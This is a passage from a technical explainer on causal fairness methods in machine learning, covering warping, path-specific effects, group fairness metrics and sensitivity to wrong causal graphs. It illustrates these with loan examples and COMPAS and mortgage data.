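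Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct. The credit data belong to Experian, the credit-reporting company where the researchers worked, so outsiders can't easily check that result. With simpler logistic models, the penalty changed little on the credit data. The researchers suspect those models were too inflexible to absorb much of the direct effect. With either kind of model, the penalty targets a direct effect, and any direct effect depends on which features the lender recorded.

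### Limiting the effects that remain

Induced discrimination is a problem for any method that only sets unfair effects to zero. The model trained without gender has no direct effect, so it would pass a test of that effect alone. Plečko and Bareinboim solve this problem by requiring accepted effects to be as large in the predictions as in the actual outcome. Their algorithm takes data, a prediction model and a list of the effects that count as a business necessity, and checks the direct, indirect and spurious effects in turn. The model passes only if every effect on the list meets this requirement and every other effect is zero.

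Suppose the past scores in the loan example are the actual outcome, and the list contains the indirect effect but not the direct one. A new model must then have an indirect effect of nine points. The model trained without gender fails this requirement because its indirect effect is 11.2 points.

However, the algorithm checks only the total for each type of effect. A model that gave 4.5 points per unit of career, three per unit of age and nothing for income would have no direct effect, an indirect effect of nine points and a spurious effect of three. It would pass even if the spurious effect were on the list, although it ignores income and greatly exaggerates the effect of career. Checking every path separately would expose this, and Plečko and Bareinboim say their algorithm extends to such checks, but a large graph can have too many paths for this to be practical.

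They applied the algorithm to predictions by Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS. In their scenario, a court accepts differences due to age and gender (the spurious effect) but not the direct or indirect effects of race. Positive numbers in the table mean a higher rate for non-white defendants, in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals:

| Effect | Actual reoffending | Northpointe's predictions | Predictions after fairadapt |
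|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 ± 2.6 | 6.0 ± 3.0 | −0.7 ± 1.1 |
| Indirect | 5.1 ± 1.2 | 7.7 ± 1.5 | 0.3 ± 2.0 |
| Spurious | 3.2 ± 1.5 | 3.8 ± 1.6 | 2.8 ± 1.2 |

Northpointe's predictions fail because their direct and indirect effects differ significantly from zero. The predictions corrected with fairadapt pass. For both sets of predictions, the spurious effect does not differ significantly from the one in actual reoffending. This is weak evidence that the effects are equal, because in a small data set even a considerable difference may not be significant. A regulator could ask the company to show that any difference is below a stated limit.

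If the court also accepted the indirect effect, Northpointe's predictions would overstate it by about 2.7 points. The corrected predictions would understate it by almost five points, and could fail for that reason. The rule therefore prevents a decision-maker from reducing an accepted disparity below its real-world size, even voluntarily. The real-world size is also a doubtful standard if police detect reoffending more often in some groups than in others.

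Partial warping has no separate test of this kind. In the loan example, removing the pay arrow and the lender's preference does not change the six points that begin with the career arrow. A model that accurately predicts the warped scores therefore reproduces those six points without exaggerating them.

Comparing groups becomes impractical for a continuous attribute such as age, because 50 different ages form 1,225 pairs. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) instead uses derivatives, which measure how much one variable changes when another changes slightly. The derivatives of the arrows along an unfair path must multiply to zero, and each arrow's derivative along an accepted path must match its derivative in the real process. The second requirement would also rule out the model that ignores income, because an extra unit of income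 raises the real score but not the prediction.

The stricter conditions can conflict. Suppose a court wants to predict reoffending and accepts the effect of age through prior offences, but not its direct effect. If each prior offence raises the risk more for younger people than for older ones, an accurate model has to weigh offences differently by age. Banning a direct effect of age rules this out, so no model can meet both conditions.

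Edström and colleagues' algorithm adjusts a model to meet both conditions if possible and otherwise lets the user choose a compromise. They tested it on simulated data and compared it with two earlier methods that can handle continuous attributes. It performed better when the evaluation also included how well the predictions matched the accepted effects, but neither earlier method explicitly tries to match them. They also illustrated the algorithm on real data from COMPAS.

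## Accuracy and group fairness after warping

Removing the effects of a protected attribute usually makes a model less accurate on recorded outcomes, as Nabi and Shpitser's constraint did with the Adult data. An imperfect model also can't satisfy all the common metrics that auditors use to compare groups if one group has good outcomes more often than the other. Leininger and colleagues argue that both problems disappear in the fair world, and that warping comes close enough to that world to resolve them in practice.

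### Three group metrics

Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for loans, and 40 of the women and 60 of the men would repay. These shares are the groups' base rates. The bank's model approves 80 percent of the people who would repay and 20 percent of those who would not, whatever their gender:

| Metric | What must be equal | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | share of applicants approved | 44% | 56% |
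| Equalized odds | share approved among those who would repay | 80% | 80% |
| Equalized odds | share approved among those who would not | 20% | 20% |
| Predictive parity | share of approved applicants who repay | 73% | 86% |

Demographic parity is another name for statistical parity. The model satisfies only equalized odds. If p is a group's base rate, t the share of repayers the model approves and f the share of non-repayers it approves, the share of approved applicants who repay is

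p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

If t and f are the same for both groups but p differs, the result differs too. Two 2017 papers, one by Chouldechova and one by Kleinberg and colleagues, established the general rule, known as the impossibility theorem. A model can satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity only if the groups have equal base rates or its predictions are perfect.

Demographic parity conflicts with accuracy. A perfect model would approve 40 women and 60 men, so the bank would have to make 20 wrong decisions to reach parity, such as refusing 20 men who would repay. The model already satisfies equalized odds, because it makes no errors in either group. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* uses this difference to explain why researchers disagree about whether fairness reduces accuracy. Those who find that it doesn't often study equalized odds or calibration, which requires predicted probabilities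 to be correct within each group.

### Equal base rates in the fair world

If 60 of the 100 women would repay too, the same model approves 56 women, of whom 48 repay, and it satisfies all three metrics. The fair world has equal base rates if, as Leininger and colleagues assume, nothing influences the attribute or shares a cause with it. The attribute has no effects there either, so the features and the outcome are jointly statistically independent of it. If a model uses only these features, its predictions and the outcome are also jointly independent of the attribute. All three metrics compare rates calculated from predictions and outcomes, so each rate is the same in both groups.

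Equal base rates and equal approval rates would not be enough without this joint independence. Suppose 60 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men would repay, and a bank approves exactly those 60 men but picks 60 of the 100 women by lottery. All the approved men would repay, but only about 36 of the approved women would.

The assumption about shared causes fails in the loan example because men and women differ in age, so their average fair-world scores are 16 for men and 13 for women. Suppose people repay if their score is at least 13. If we ignore age differences within each gender and the noise in the score, 50 percent of women and 76 percent of men would repay in the fair world. These base rates differ, so the impossibility theorem applies again.

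Among people of the same age, all three metrics still hold. A model that correctly estimates fair-world probabilities from age and the warped features is also calibrated for both genders. But demographic parity and equalized odds fail overall, because older applicants get higher predictions and more of them are men. Leininger and colleagues say that equal base rates are justified if real differences between groups come entirely from historical discrimination and biased data collection. An analyst who can't defend that assumption should not expect all three metrics to hold after warping.

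### Tests on simulated and real loans

Leininger and colleagues tested the argument in the 25 simulation runs mentioned earlier, each with 10,000 credit applicants. They then used 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022, of which 5.2 percent came from Black applicants and the rest from white applicants. The features were the loan amount, its purpose and the applicant's debt ratio. For each metric in the table, 1 means no difference between the groups, and the two error columns together cover equalized odds:

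| Data | Demographic parity | False positives | False negatives | Predictive parity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, real world | 0.825 | 0.782 | 0.954 | 0.986 | 0.887 |
| Simulation, true fair world | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.897 |
| Simulation, fairadapt | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.984 | 0.975 | 0.886 |
| Simulation, residual-based warping | 0.982 | 0.964 | 0.974 | 0.971 | 0.893 |
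| Wisconsin, real world | 0.809 | 0.840 | 0.823 | 0.891 | 0.716 |
| Wisconsin, fairadapt | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.990 | 0.712 |
| Wisconsin, residual-based warping | 0.994 | 0.988 | 0.990 | 0.975 | 0.713 |

AUC measures how well a model ranks people. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with a positive outcome gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen person with a negative one, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

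The group metrics change as the theory predicts. Warping improves all of them except predictive parity in the simulation, which was already 0.986 and fell slightly. Afterwards, no difference between groups exceeds 3.6 percentage points in the simulation or 2.5 points in Wisconsin.

In Wisconsin, lenders approved 48.6 percent of Black applicants and 67.9 percent of white applicants. Warping raised the Black applicants' rate to 67.9 percent, turning about 840 refusals into approvals. Closing the whole gap is right only if age and gender, the confounders in the graph, account for none of it.

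Nobody can compare the Wisconsin results with a true fair world, so Leininger and colleagues devised an indirect check, called appFiND in the published version of their paper. They trained 11 models on real data, with increasing penalties on the difference between the groups' average predictions. AUC fell on real test data as the penalty increased. It rose on simulated data from the true fair world, because the groups have the same outcomes there. AUC also rose on warped and adapted data, both in the simulation and in Wisconsin, and they conclude that these data approximate the fair world.

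The check can detect a correction that leaves a large gap between the groups, but it is much less able to show that the right individuals got the right values. A cruder method could probably produce the same rising curve by changing the wrong refusals to raise Black applicants' approval rate to 67.9 percent.

### What accuracy on warped data measures

The Wisconsin AUCs of 0.716 and 0.713 measure different things. The first measures how well a model trained on real records matches lenders' actual decisions, and the second how well a model trained on warped records matches decisions that warping has partly rewritten. Their similarity doesn't show that fairness barely reduced accuracy, because neither measures how well the warped-world model would predict real decisions. White applicants, whose records warping does not change, also make up almost 95 percent of the data, so even serious errors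 in the Black applicants' warped records might barely affect the second figure.

High accuracy on labels that a method produced is weak evidence for the method. If a faulty program replaced every outcome with whether the loan exceeded $200,000, a model could predict the new outcomes perfectly. Leininger and colleagues tested each model in the table on data from its own world, so even the 0.893 from the simulation measures agreement with warped outcomes. A simulation allows a stronger test, which is to train a model on warped data and compare its predictions with outcomes in the true fair world.

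The loan example shows how much depends on the choice of outcomes. With equal numbers of women and men of the same age, and men as the reference group, the models' mean squared errors exceed the lowest possible error by these amounts:

| Model | Error on real scores | Error on fair-world scores |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world model | 0 | 84.5 |
| Direct effect removed by averaging over gender | 4 | 62.5 |
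| Same prediction for everyone (the real average) | 60.25 | 60.25 |
| Warped-world model | 84.5 | 0 |

On real scores, the warped-world model does worse than giving everyone the same prediction, because it overestimates every woman's score by 13 points. Much of this error comes from the choice of reference group. If the fair world were halfway between the men's and the women's, predictions would be 6.5 points too high for women and 6.5 points too low for men, and the error on real scores would be 42.25.

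### Which outcomes to trust

Leininger and colleagues reply that real outcomes reflect past discrimination, so accuracy measured against them is biased. They build on a 2019 paper by Wick and colleagues, who simulated fair labels and found that fairness and accuracy improved together with these labels. They add that basing approvals on historical disparities would be unjust, and that banks should actively compensate for those disparities.

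Whether this reply succeeds depends on what the recorded outcome stands for. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018) distinguishes the recorded outcome from the "construct", the quantity that matters for the decision. A court, for instance, wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but its records show only whether the police arrested him again. Yeom and Tschantz argue for demographic parity under a worldview called "We're All Equal", in which the construct doesn't differ between groups even if the records do, and for equalized odds if the records are accurate. They think neither assumption is likely to be exactly true, and propose intermediate worldviews with a parameter for how biased the records are.

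The outcome in the Wisconsin data is the lender's decision to grant a loan. If lenders refused Black applicants who would have repaid, a model that approves those applicants may predict repayment better. Low accuracy on the recorded decisions would then not count against the model, and this argument is convincing.

This argument is less convincing if the outcome is repayment, because the bank's records may correctly show that women in Amina's position repay less often. Leininger and colleagues note that the fair world resembles the "We're All Equal" worldview, because the outcome is independent of the attribute in both. But that worldview describes people as they are now, while the fair world describes them as they would be without the attribute's effects. Higher accuracy on warped repayments therefore doesn't reduce the losses a bank accepts by using fair-world predictions, or help borrowers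 who take on debts they can't repay.

### The cost of removing each effect

*Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* measures how much removing each of the direct, indirect and spurious effects increases a model's error on recorded outcomes. It compares models that remove different combinations of these effects, and averages the increase for each effect over all orders of removal.

In 2018 US census data on salaries, removing any of the three effects of gender increased the error, and removing the indirect effect increased it the most. Removing the direct effect reduced the gap between women and men the most per unit of added error.

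For COMPAS, removing the indirect effect of race lowered AUC by about 12 percent and the disparity by 5 percentage points. Removing the spurious effect lowered them by 6 percent and 3 points, and removing the direct effect made little difference. A court that wanted the largest reduction in disparity for a given loss of accuracy would start with the spurious effect, which the fair world leaves in place.

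### Policies that every decision-maker would reject

A more general objection concerns the decisions themselves. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) imagine a college that can admit a fixed share of its applicants. Its decision-makers all want more graduates and differ only in how much they also value admitting students from an underrepresented group. A policy is "strongly Pareto dominated" if all of them would prefer the same alternative.

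They prove that policies satisfying any of several causal definitions of fairness, including counterfactual and path-specific fairness, are almost always dominated in this way. "Almost always" is used here in a technical sense, meaning that the exceptions are distributions of applicants that would occur only by coincidence.

The proof starts from the fact that an efficient policy sets one cut-off for each group and admits the applicants above it. With two groups, the number of places and one fairness condition determine both cut-offs, so any further condition can hold only by coincidence. In a simulation of 100,000 applicants, each fairness definition tested led to fewer graduates and less diversity than some other policy.

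Counterfactual fairness can have an even more extreme result, forcing the college to admit students by lottery. The highest chance of admission any applicant has must equal the average chance of all the records she might have had as a member of the other group. That average can equal the maximum only if every one of those records also has the maximum chance. If any test score is possible in the counterfactual, everyone in the other group must have that chance, and repeating the argument extends it to everyone in her own group. If the college also knows applicants' ages, and race doesn't affect age, it may select by age but still not by test score.

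The lottery result does not apply to rank-preserving warping of numerical features, because that method gives each woman a single counterfactual value instead of a range. Nilforoshan and colleagues discuss a similar exception. If race changed every test score by the same amount, the college could satisfy the definition with two cut-offs that differ by that amount. They expect this to be rare, since the effect of race probably varies between applicants.

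The loan example is one of these exceptions, because warping adds 13 points to every woman's score. If a lender has a fixed number of loans and approves the highest warped scores, it makes the same choices as a lender who uses real scores but values lending to a woman at 13 extra points. The second lender would not prefer any other policy, so the warped policy is not strongly dominated.

With several features, however, warping can change how women rank against each other. Suppose the bank has one loan left. Amina has a 0.30 chance of repaying in the real world and 0.97 in the fair world, while another woman has chances of 0.50 and 0.90. If the bank uses fair-world predictions, it chooses Amina. Choosing the other woman would give loans to just as many women and make repayment more likely, so anyone who cares only about those two things would prefer it. Such reversals are likely in practice,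 since warping changed some women's predictions much more than others' in the German Credit data.

A defender of the fair world could answer that discrimination has harmed Amina more, which gives her a stronger claim to the loan. The theorem doesn't refute this view, because it covers only decision-makers who value real outcomes and group membership. But it shows that acting on this view can reduce repayments without helping any more women.

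### From scores to decisions

A small difference in scores can become a large difference in decisions. Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give the example of a company that used to hire 49 percent of female and 51 percent of male applicants. An accurate model scores every woman 0.49 and every man 0.51. If the company hires everyone with a score of at least 0.5, it hires all the men and none of the women, and the gap in hiring rates grows from 2 to 100 percentage points.

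They call the change caused by the cut-off the margin complement:

M = 1(S ≥ t) − S

S is the score, t is the cut-off, and 1(S ≥ t) equals 1 if the score reaches the cut-off and 0 otherwise. M is 0.49 for each man and −0.49 for each woman, so the cut-off accounts for 98 of the 100 points.

A cut-off can also move a disparity from one path to another. In an extended example, the score is 0.1, plus 0.1 for being a man and 0.5 for having a PhD. Suppose 50 percent of women and 70 percent of men have a PhD. The average scores are then 0.35 and 0.55, a gap of 20 points, half direct and half indirect. With a cut-off of 0.5, the company hires everyone with a PhD and nobody else. The gap in hiring rates is still 20 points, but all of it is now indirect.

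Plecko and Bareinboim conclude that a court that accepts a path as a business necessity must also decide whether to accept the effect that the cut-off adds along that path. They call the business necessity "strong" if the court accepts this added effect and "weak" if it does not. In their analysis of COMPAS with a cut-off of 50 percent, the cut-off contributed to the effect of race along all three paths, including the direct path, which business necessity did not cover in their scenario.

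Predictive parity and calibration do little to stop a model from exaggerating a real disparity. Yeom and Tschantz show that a model can satisfy predictive parity and still exaggerate the disparity to any extent, and that applying a cut-off to a calibrated score can have the same effect.

If full warping gives both groups the same distribution of predictions, any cut-off approves an equal share of each group. Equal averages don't guarantee equal approval rates. For example, if every woman's prediction is 0.6, while half the men get 0.4 and half get 0.8, both groups average 0.6, but a cut-off of 0.5 approves all the women and half the men. The penalty in appFiND compares only averages, so an auditor should also check approval rates.

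Cut-offs matter most when a correction deliberately leaves part of the gap in place. Suppose the lender in the loan example approves scores of at least 13, and ignore age differences within each gender and the noise in the score, as before. Partial warping here removes unequal pay and the lender's preference for men but keeps the effects of career choice:

| Scores used | Average gap | Women approved | Men approved |
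|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 16 | 0.1% | 76% |
| Partially warped | 9 | 8% | 76% |
| Fully warped | 3 | 50% | 76% |

Partial warping removes almost half of the gap in scores but only about a tenth of the gap in approvals. With a cut-off of 5, it would reduce the gap in approvals from 88 to 31 percentage points. A regulator who accepts the effects of career choice on the score may therefore still need to decide how large a gap in approvals to allow.

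## When the graph is wrong or the counterfactual cannot be known

The approval rates in the loan example are exact because we know its equations. A real lender has to assume that its graph is correct, that no important common cause is missing from its records, and that people would keep their ranks in the fair world. Data can contradict some of these assumptions but not all.

### A missing arrow

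To test the effect of a wrong graph, Bothmann and colleagues repeated their credit simulation but made gender influence age. The graph they gave to the warping methods lacked the arrow from gender to age, so neither method corrected the women's ages. In the true fair world, the gap in predicted risk would be zero.

| Result with the wrong graph | Residual-based warping | fairadapt |
|---|---|---|
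| Average gap before correction | 0.172 | 0.172 |
| Average gap after correction | 0.036 | 0.056 |
| Range of that gap in the middle 95% of runs | 0.020 to 0.051 | 0.024 to 0.088 |
| Runs rejecting equality with the fair world, credit amount | 17% | 12% |
| Runs rejecting equality, savings | 4% | 93% |
| Runs rejecting equality, risk | 0% | 90% |

Residual-based warping still removed about four fifths of the gap and fairadapt about two thirds. But neither range includes zero, so the error is systematic and more data would not remove it. Under residual-based warping, the test did not reject equality for risk in any run, even though women's predictions were still 2.4 percentage points too low on average, so a method can easily pass this test without removing the whole gap.

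A check of approval rates would also have missed the problem, because after residual-based warping the model classed the same share of women and men as good risks. Only the false positive rates differed clearly. The rate for women was 29 percent lower than the rate for men.

One can't detect the error from the size of the remaining gap either. If gender did cause the difference in age in the loan example, the three-point gap left after warping would be a mistake, but the lender's records would be the same.

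The privilege-score simulation has a matching variant, in which Bothmann and colleagues again let gender influence age and left the arrow out of the graph. Their 90 percent intervals contained the true value this often:

| Quantity | Residual-based warping | fairadapt |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege score | 94.9% | 94.0% |
| Contribution through credit amount | 92.4% | 94.2% |
| Contribution through savings | 79.8% | 93.7% |
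| Global intercept | 31.3% | 82.0% |
| Individual intercept | 72.8% | 92.3% |

With the wrong graph, the total still looks sound but its parts do not. The residual-based interval for the global intercept contained the truth only 31 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent with the correct graph. This matters because analysts look to the intercepts for signs of direct discrimination. The total does well partly because its interval is wide, averaging 0.28 compared with 0.06 for the global intercept, so it can still contain the truth despite errors that would make the narrower interval miss it.

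Bothmann and colleagues conclude that residual-based warping is more robust to a wrong graph, and they use it for their main results. That choice is reasonable for the privilege score, where residual-based warping had smaller errors, but fairadapt had better coverage for the attribution.

The error in this simulation is also extreme. According to the published equations, women are 22 years old on average and men 49. A lender would almost certainly notice such a difference, and a smaller one might do less damage.

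The loan example shows how a total can be exactly right and its attribution wrong. Suppose the analyst leaves out the arrow from career to income. She then compares the woman's income of 5 with that of all women of her age, who earn 0 on average, and moves her to the same rank among all men of that age, who earn 7 on average. The result is 12, the same as before, but the contributions change:

| Graph | Career arrow | Pay arrow | Age arrow | Intercept | Privilege score |
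|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As drawn | −6 | −3 | none | −4 | −13 |
| Without career → income | −2 | −7 | none | −4 | −13 |
| With gender → age added | −6 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −16 |

If the graph omits the arrow from career to income, the analysis attributes four points to pay instead of career, and the analyst does not learn that she needed a partially warped income. She can detect this mistake in the records, because among women of the same age, better careers go with higher incomes, which the graph rules out. Deciding whether to add an arrow from gender to age requires outside knowledge, because men are older than women in the records whether or not gender is the cause.

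### Common causes that nobody recorded

A graph can correctly show all the arrows between recorded features and still omit a common cause, such as family wealth. Fernandes Machado and colleagues point out that even assigning the attribute at random would not rule out a hidden variable that affects both the mediators and the outcome.

Take a smaller loan example in which career is the only mediator. Family wealth H is missing from the records and is equally distributed among women and men. L stands for luck, which is independent of wealth and has the same distribution:

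Career = 2A + H + L

Score = 4A + career + 2H

The true direct effect of being a man is four points and the indirect effect, through career, is two, so the gap is six. To estimate the direct effect, the lender compares men and women with the same career. The men got two units of that career for being men, so the women must have had two more units of wealth and luck combined. On average, one of those units is wealth, which adds two points to the women's scores. The men therefore appear to have a direct advantage of only two points, and the lender attributes the other four points of the gap to career.

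If a unit of wealth adds b points to the score instead of two, the estimated direct effect is 4 − b and the estimated indirect effect is 2 + b:

| Points per unit of wealth (b) | Estimated direct effect | Estimated indirect effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | −2 | 8 | 6 |

The lender seems not to discriminate at four points per unit and to favour women at six. Full warping would still close the six-point gap in every row. A partial correction that removes only the lender's preference for men would wrongly add two points to women's scores instead of four at b = 2.

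A sensitivity analysis does this calculation in reverse. A lender who estimates a direct effect of 2 doesn't know b, but the true effect is 2 + b. If wealth plausibly adds between zero and three points per unit, the true effect lies between 2 and 5. It could be zero only if wealth lowered people's scores, so the conclusion that the lender favours men is fairly safe.

*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* applies this idea without assuming linear equations. The analyst sets a limit on the strength of the hidden confounding, and the method calculates the largest and smallest direct, indirect and spurious effects possible within that limit. The limit is hard to choose. One option is to compare the hidden factor with a recorded one, as Tenev did when he asked whether a factor as influential as the credit score could explain the remaining disparities in mortgage approvals.

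Fernandes Machado and colleagues are more cautious. Sequential transport always gives a well-defined result, since it uses only the observed distributions and the graph, but they call the result causal only if there are no hidden common causes. Otherwise it only describes how the groups differ. In the wealth example, men do score two points more than women in the same career, but the gap would shrink by four points rather than two if the lender stopped favouring men.

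### Bounds over several graphs

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, from October 2025, deals with hidden causes and uncertain graphs together. The method has four steps:

1. A search algorithm finds the graphs that are compatible with the records, including graphs with hidden common causes.
2. The analyst deletes graphs that contradict what people know about the subject, such as one in which a criminal record influences a person's race.
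3. For each remaining graph, the program draws many complete models that fit the records and calculates the effect of interest in each.
4. The program pools the results from all the graphs, sorts them and reports an interval, usually without the most extreme results.

The method needs categorical data but doesn't assume linear equations. Applied to COMPAS, it gave a positive spurious effect on the risk score for being African-American rather than in any other group, and a negative direct effect for being old rather than young.

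An interval pooled across graphs can exclude every result from the correct one. Suppose 50 graphs remain, each supplying 2 percent of the results, and the program omits the lowest and highest 2.5 percent. If the correct graph implies a much larger effect than the others, all of its results could be omitted. An analyst who is mainly worried about having the wrong graph should report a separate interval for each graph.

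### Two models that fit the same data

Even with the right graph and no hidden causes, the data do not determine what would have happened to one person. The loan example assumes that the woman would keep the same noise term if she were a man. Her noise term for career is 1, so her career as a man would be 2 + 1 = 3. In a rival model, the noise term would change sign, and her career would be 2 − 1 = 1. The noise is symmetric around zero, so both models predict the same distribution of careers among women and among men. As with the two models of a recanting witness, no experiment could distinguish them.

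Many models lie between these two. Let ρ be the correlation between the noise a person has as a woman and the noise the same person would have as a man. If the noise follows bell curves, every value of ρ from −1 to 1 fits the data equally well. With the same ρ for career and income, the example woman's expected results in the fair world are:

| ρ | Career | Income | Score | Privilege score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
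| 1 (she keeps her ranks) | 3 | 12 | 19 | −13 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 9.5 | 16 | −10 |
| 0 | 2 | 7 | 13 | −7 |
| −1 (her ranks reverse) | 1 | 2 | 7 | −1 |

The women's average privilege score is −13 in every row, and so is the score of a completely average woman, because she has no good or bad luck to keep or lose. The assumption matters for people with unusual records, who are also most likely to look at their individual scores.

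A correlation between 0 and 1 seems most plausible, because talent would carry over to the fair world but luck might not. In that case, warping overestimates how well the most successful women would do and underestimates how well the least successful would do. Fernandes Machado and colleagues accept that their method selects one counterfactual from a larger set that the data allow. They contrast it with 2025 work by Balakrishnan and colleagues that describes the whole set.

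Another option is to change the definition of fairness. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) defines counterfactual fairness with resampled noise. If the new noise is unrelated to the old, this is the row with ρ = 0. The definition then no longer depends on people keeping their ranks, but it also does not account for the woman having done better than most women.

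As the example of ambition showed, partial warping depends on ranks even for results about groups. Suppose a regulator asks how many women aged 0 on the example's scale would earn at least 8 after the correction. The answer can depend on how their careers relate to the noise in pay that they would have as men:

| Relation between women's careers and their noise in pay as men | Pay arrow removed | Both arrows removed |
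|---|---|---|
| Better careers go with the worst noise | almost none | 39% |
| Unrelated | 8% | 39% |
| Better careers go with the best noise | 16% | 39% |

All three rows fit the same records. If each woman's career rank would stay the same were she a man, only the row labelled "unrelated" would be possible, because career and noise in pay are unrelated among men.

### Fairness in the worst case

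Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness*, warn that without assumptions of this kind, even infinite data cannot reliably ensure counterfactual fairness. They assume that a single noise term determines a numerical mediator and that, within each group, increasing that term always raises the mediator or always lowers it. They prove that this leaves only two possible counterfactual values. Someone at the 84th percentile of one group would be at either the 84th or the 16th percentile of the other. These are the cases ρ = 1 and ρ = −1 in the loan example.

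Since the data can't rule out either value, they propose to make predictions fair in the worse of the two cases. In the 2023 version of the paper, Ma and colleagues train ten pairs of neural networks. One network in each pair generates the mediators a person would have in the other group, and its partner tries to tell them from real ones. They then train the prediction model h to minimise

prediction error + λ · max E[(h(C, W) − h(C, Ŵ))²]

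W stands for the recorded mediators, Ŵ for the generated ones and C for the confounders. The maximum is over the ten generators, and λ sets the weight of fairness relative to accuracy.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on simulated law school data, where they knew the true counterfactuals. It outperformed seven other methods by up to about 30 percent on a measure combining accuracy and counterfactual fairness. On real COMPAS data, compared with the official score, it lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants from 42 to 35 percent and raised the false negative rate from 27 to 30 percent. These rates compare predictions with recorded reoffending, so they don't measure counterfactual fairness.

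The ten generators may also all find the same one of the two solutions, in which case the maximum would not cover the worst case. If they find both, full protection requires a woman at the 84th percentile for career to get the same prediction as a man at the 84th percentile and a man at the 16th, so the two men must also get the same prediction as each other. The same holds for every such pair, so a lender that never marks people down for a better career would have to ignore career altogether. A smaller λ avoids this by tolerating some unfairness.

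The choice between the two solutions matters less when the mediator varies little among similar people, because the solutions are then close together, as Ma and colleagues note. If careers varied a tenth as much in the loan example, the two possible careers for someone at the 84th percentile would be 0.2 units apart instead of 2. An analyst could also reject reversed ranks as implausible, since it is hard to see why the most successful women would have been the least successful had they been men, but no data set could confirm this judgement about society.

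### Checks an analyst can make

The easiest check is to compare the graph with the records. For example, if the graph has no connection between gender and age, women and men should have similar ages. The analyst can then repeat the warping with every graph that passes this check and that an informed critic might defend. *When Worlds Collide* (2017) applies the same idea to prediction, combining several causal models because nobody can validate all of a model's causal implications without further assumptions. In the loan example, the intercept is −4 under all three graphs, but whether career matters more than pay depends on which graph is used.

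Bothmann and colleagues mention that their bootstrap could include the graph search, so that each resample of the data may produce a different graph. The intervals would then reflect some of the uncertainty about the graph, but not the uncertainty about which graph is right among those that fit the data equally well.

Ma and colleagues suggest treating every feature whose role is unclear as a mediator, though they call this a heuristic. This approach guards against leaving discrimination in place but can correct too much. In the loan example, it would also remove the three points for age, even if gender has no effect on age.

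The analyst can report how strong a hidden cause would have to be to reverse the conclusion. A direct effect that stays positive throughout the plausible range is useful evidence even if its exact size is unknown.

Another check is to repeat the analysis with the other reference group. In the credit simulation with the correct graph, this hardly changed the ranking of applicants, but it did change some group metrics. Bothmann and colleagues counted how many of five metrics differed by no more than about 5 percent between women and men:

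| Reference group | Residual-based warping | fairadapt |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 4.7 of 5 | 4.3 of 5 |
| Women | 2.5 of 5 | 4.3 of 5 |

When women were the reference group, their false positive rate after residual-based warping was 44 percent higher than men's. Bothmann and colleagues don't consider these metrics a valid test of their method, but a lender whose regulator uses them would want to know that their values depend on the direction of warping. Agreement between the two directions is limited evidence, because both use the same graph and the same assumption about ranks.

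The analyst should also check that the groups overlap, meaning that at every combination of confounder values in the data, the probability of belonging to each group is above 0 and below 1. She can estimate this probability for each person and look for values close to 0 or 1. The privilege-score simulation with the missing arrow would fail this check. Under its equations, about 44 percent of men are over 50 but only one woman in 1,000 is, and a data set of 1,000 applicants contains only about 310 women. Some of the poor coverage may therefore come from the lack of comparable people rather than from the missing arrow.

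With partial warping, the analyst should check overlap separately for each version of a feature and leave out any version for which the records contain no comparable people.
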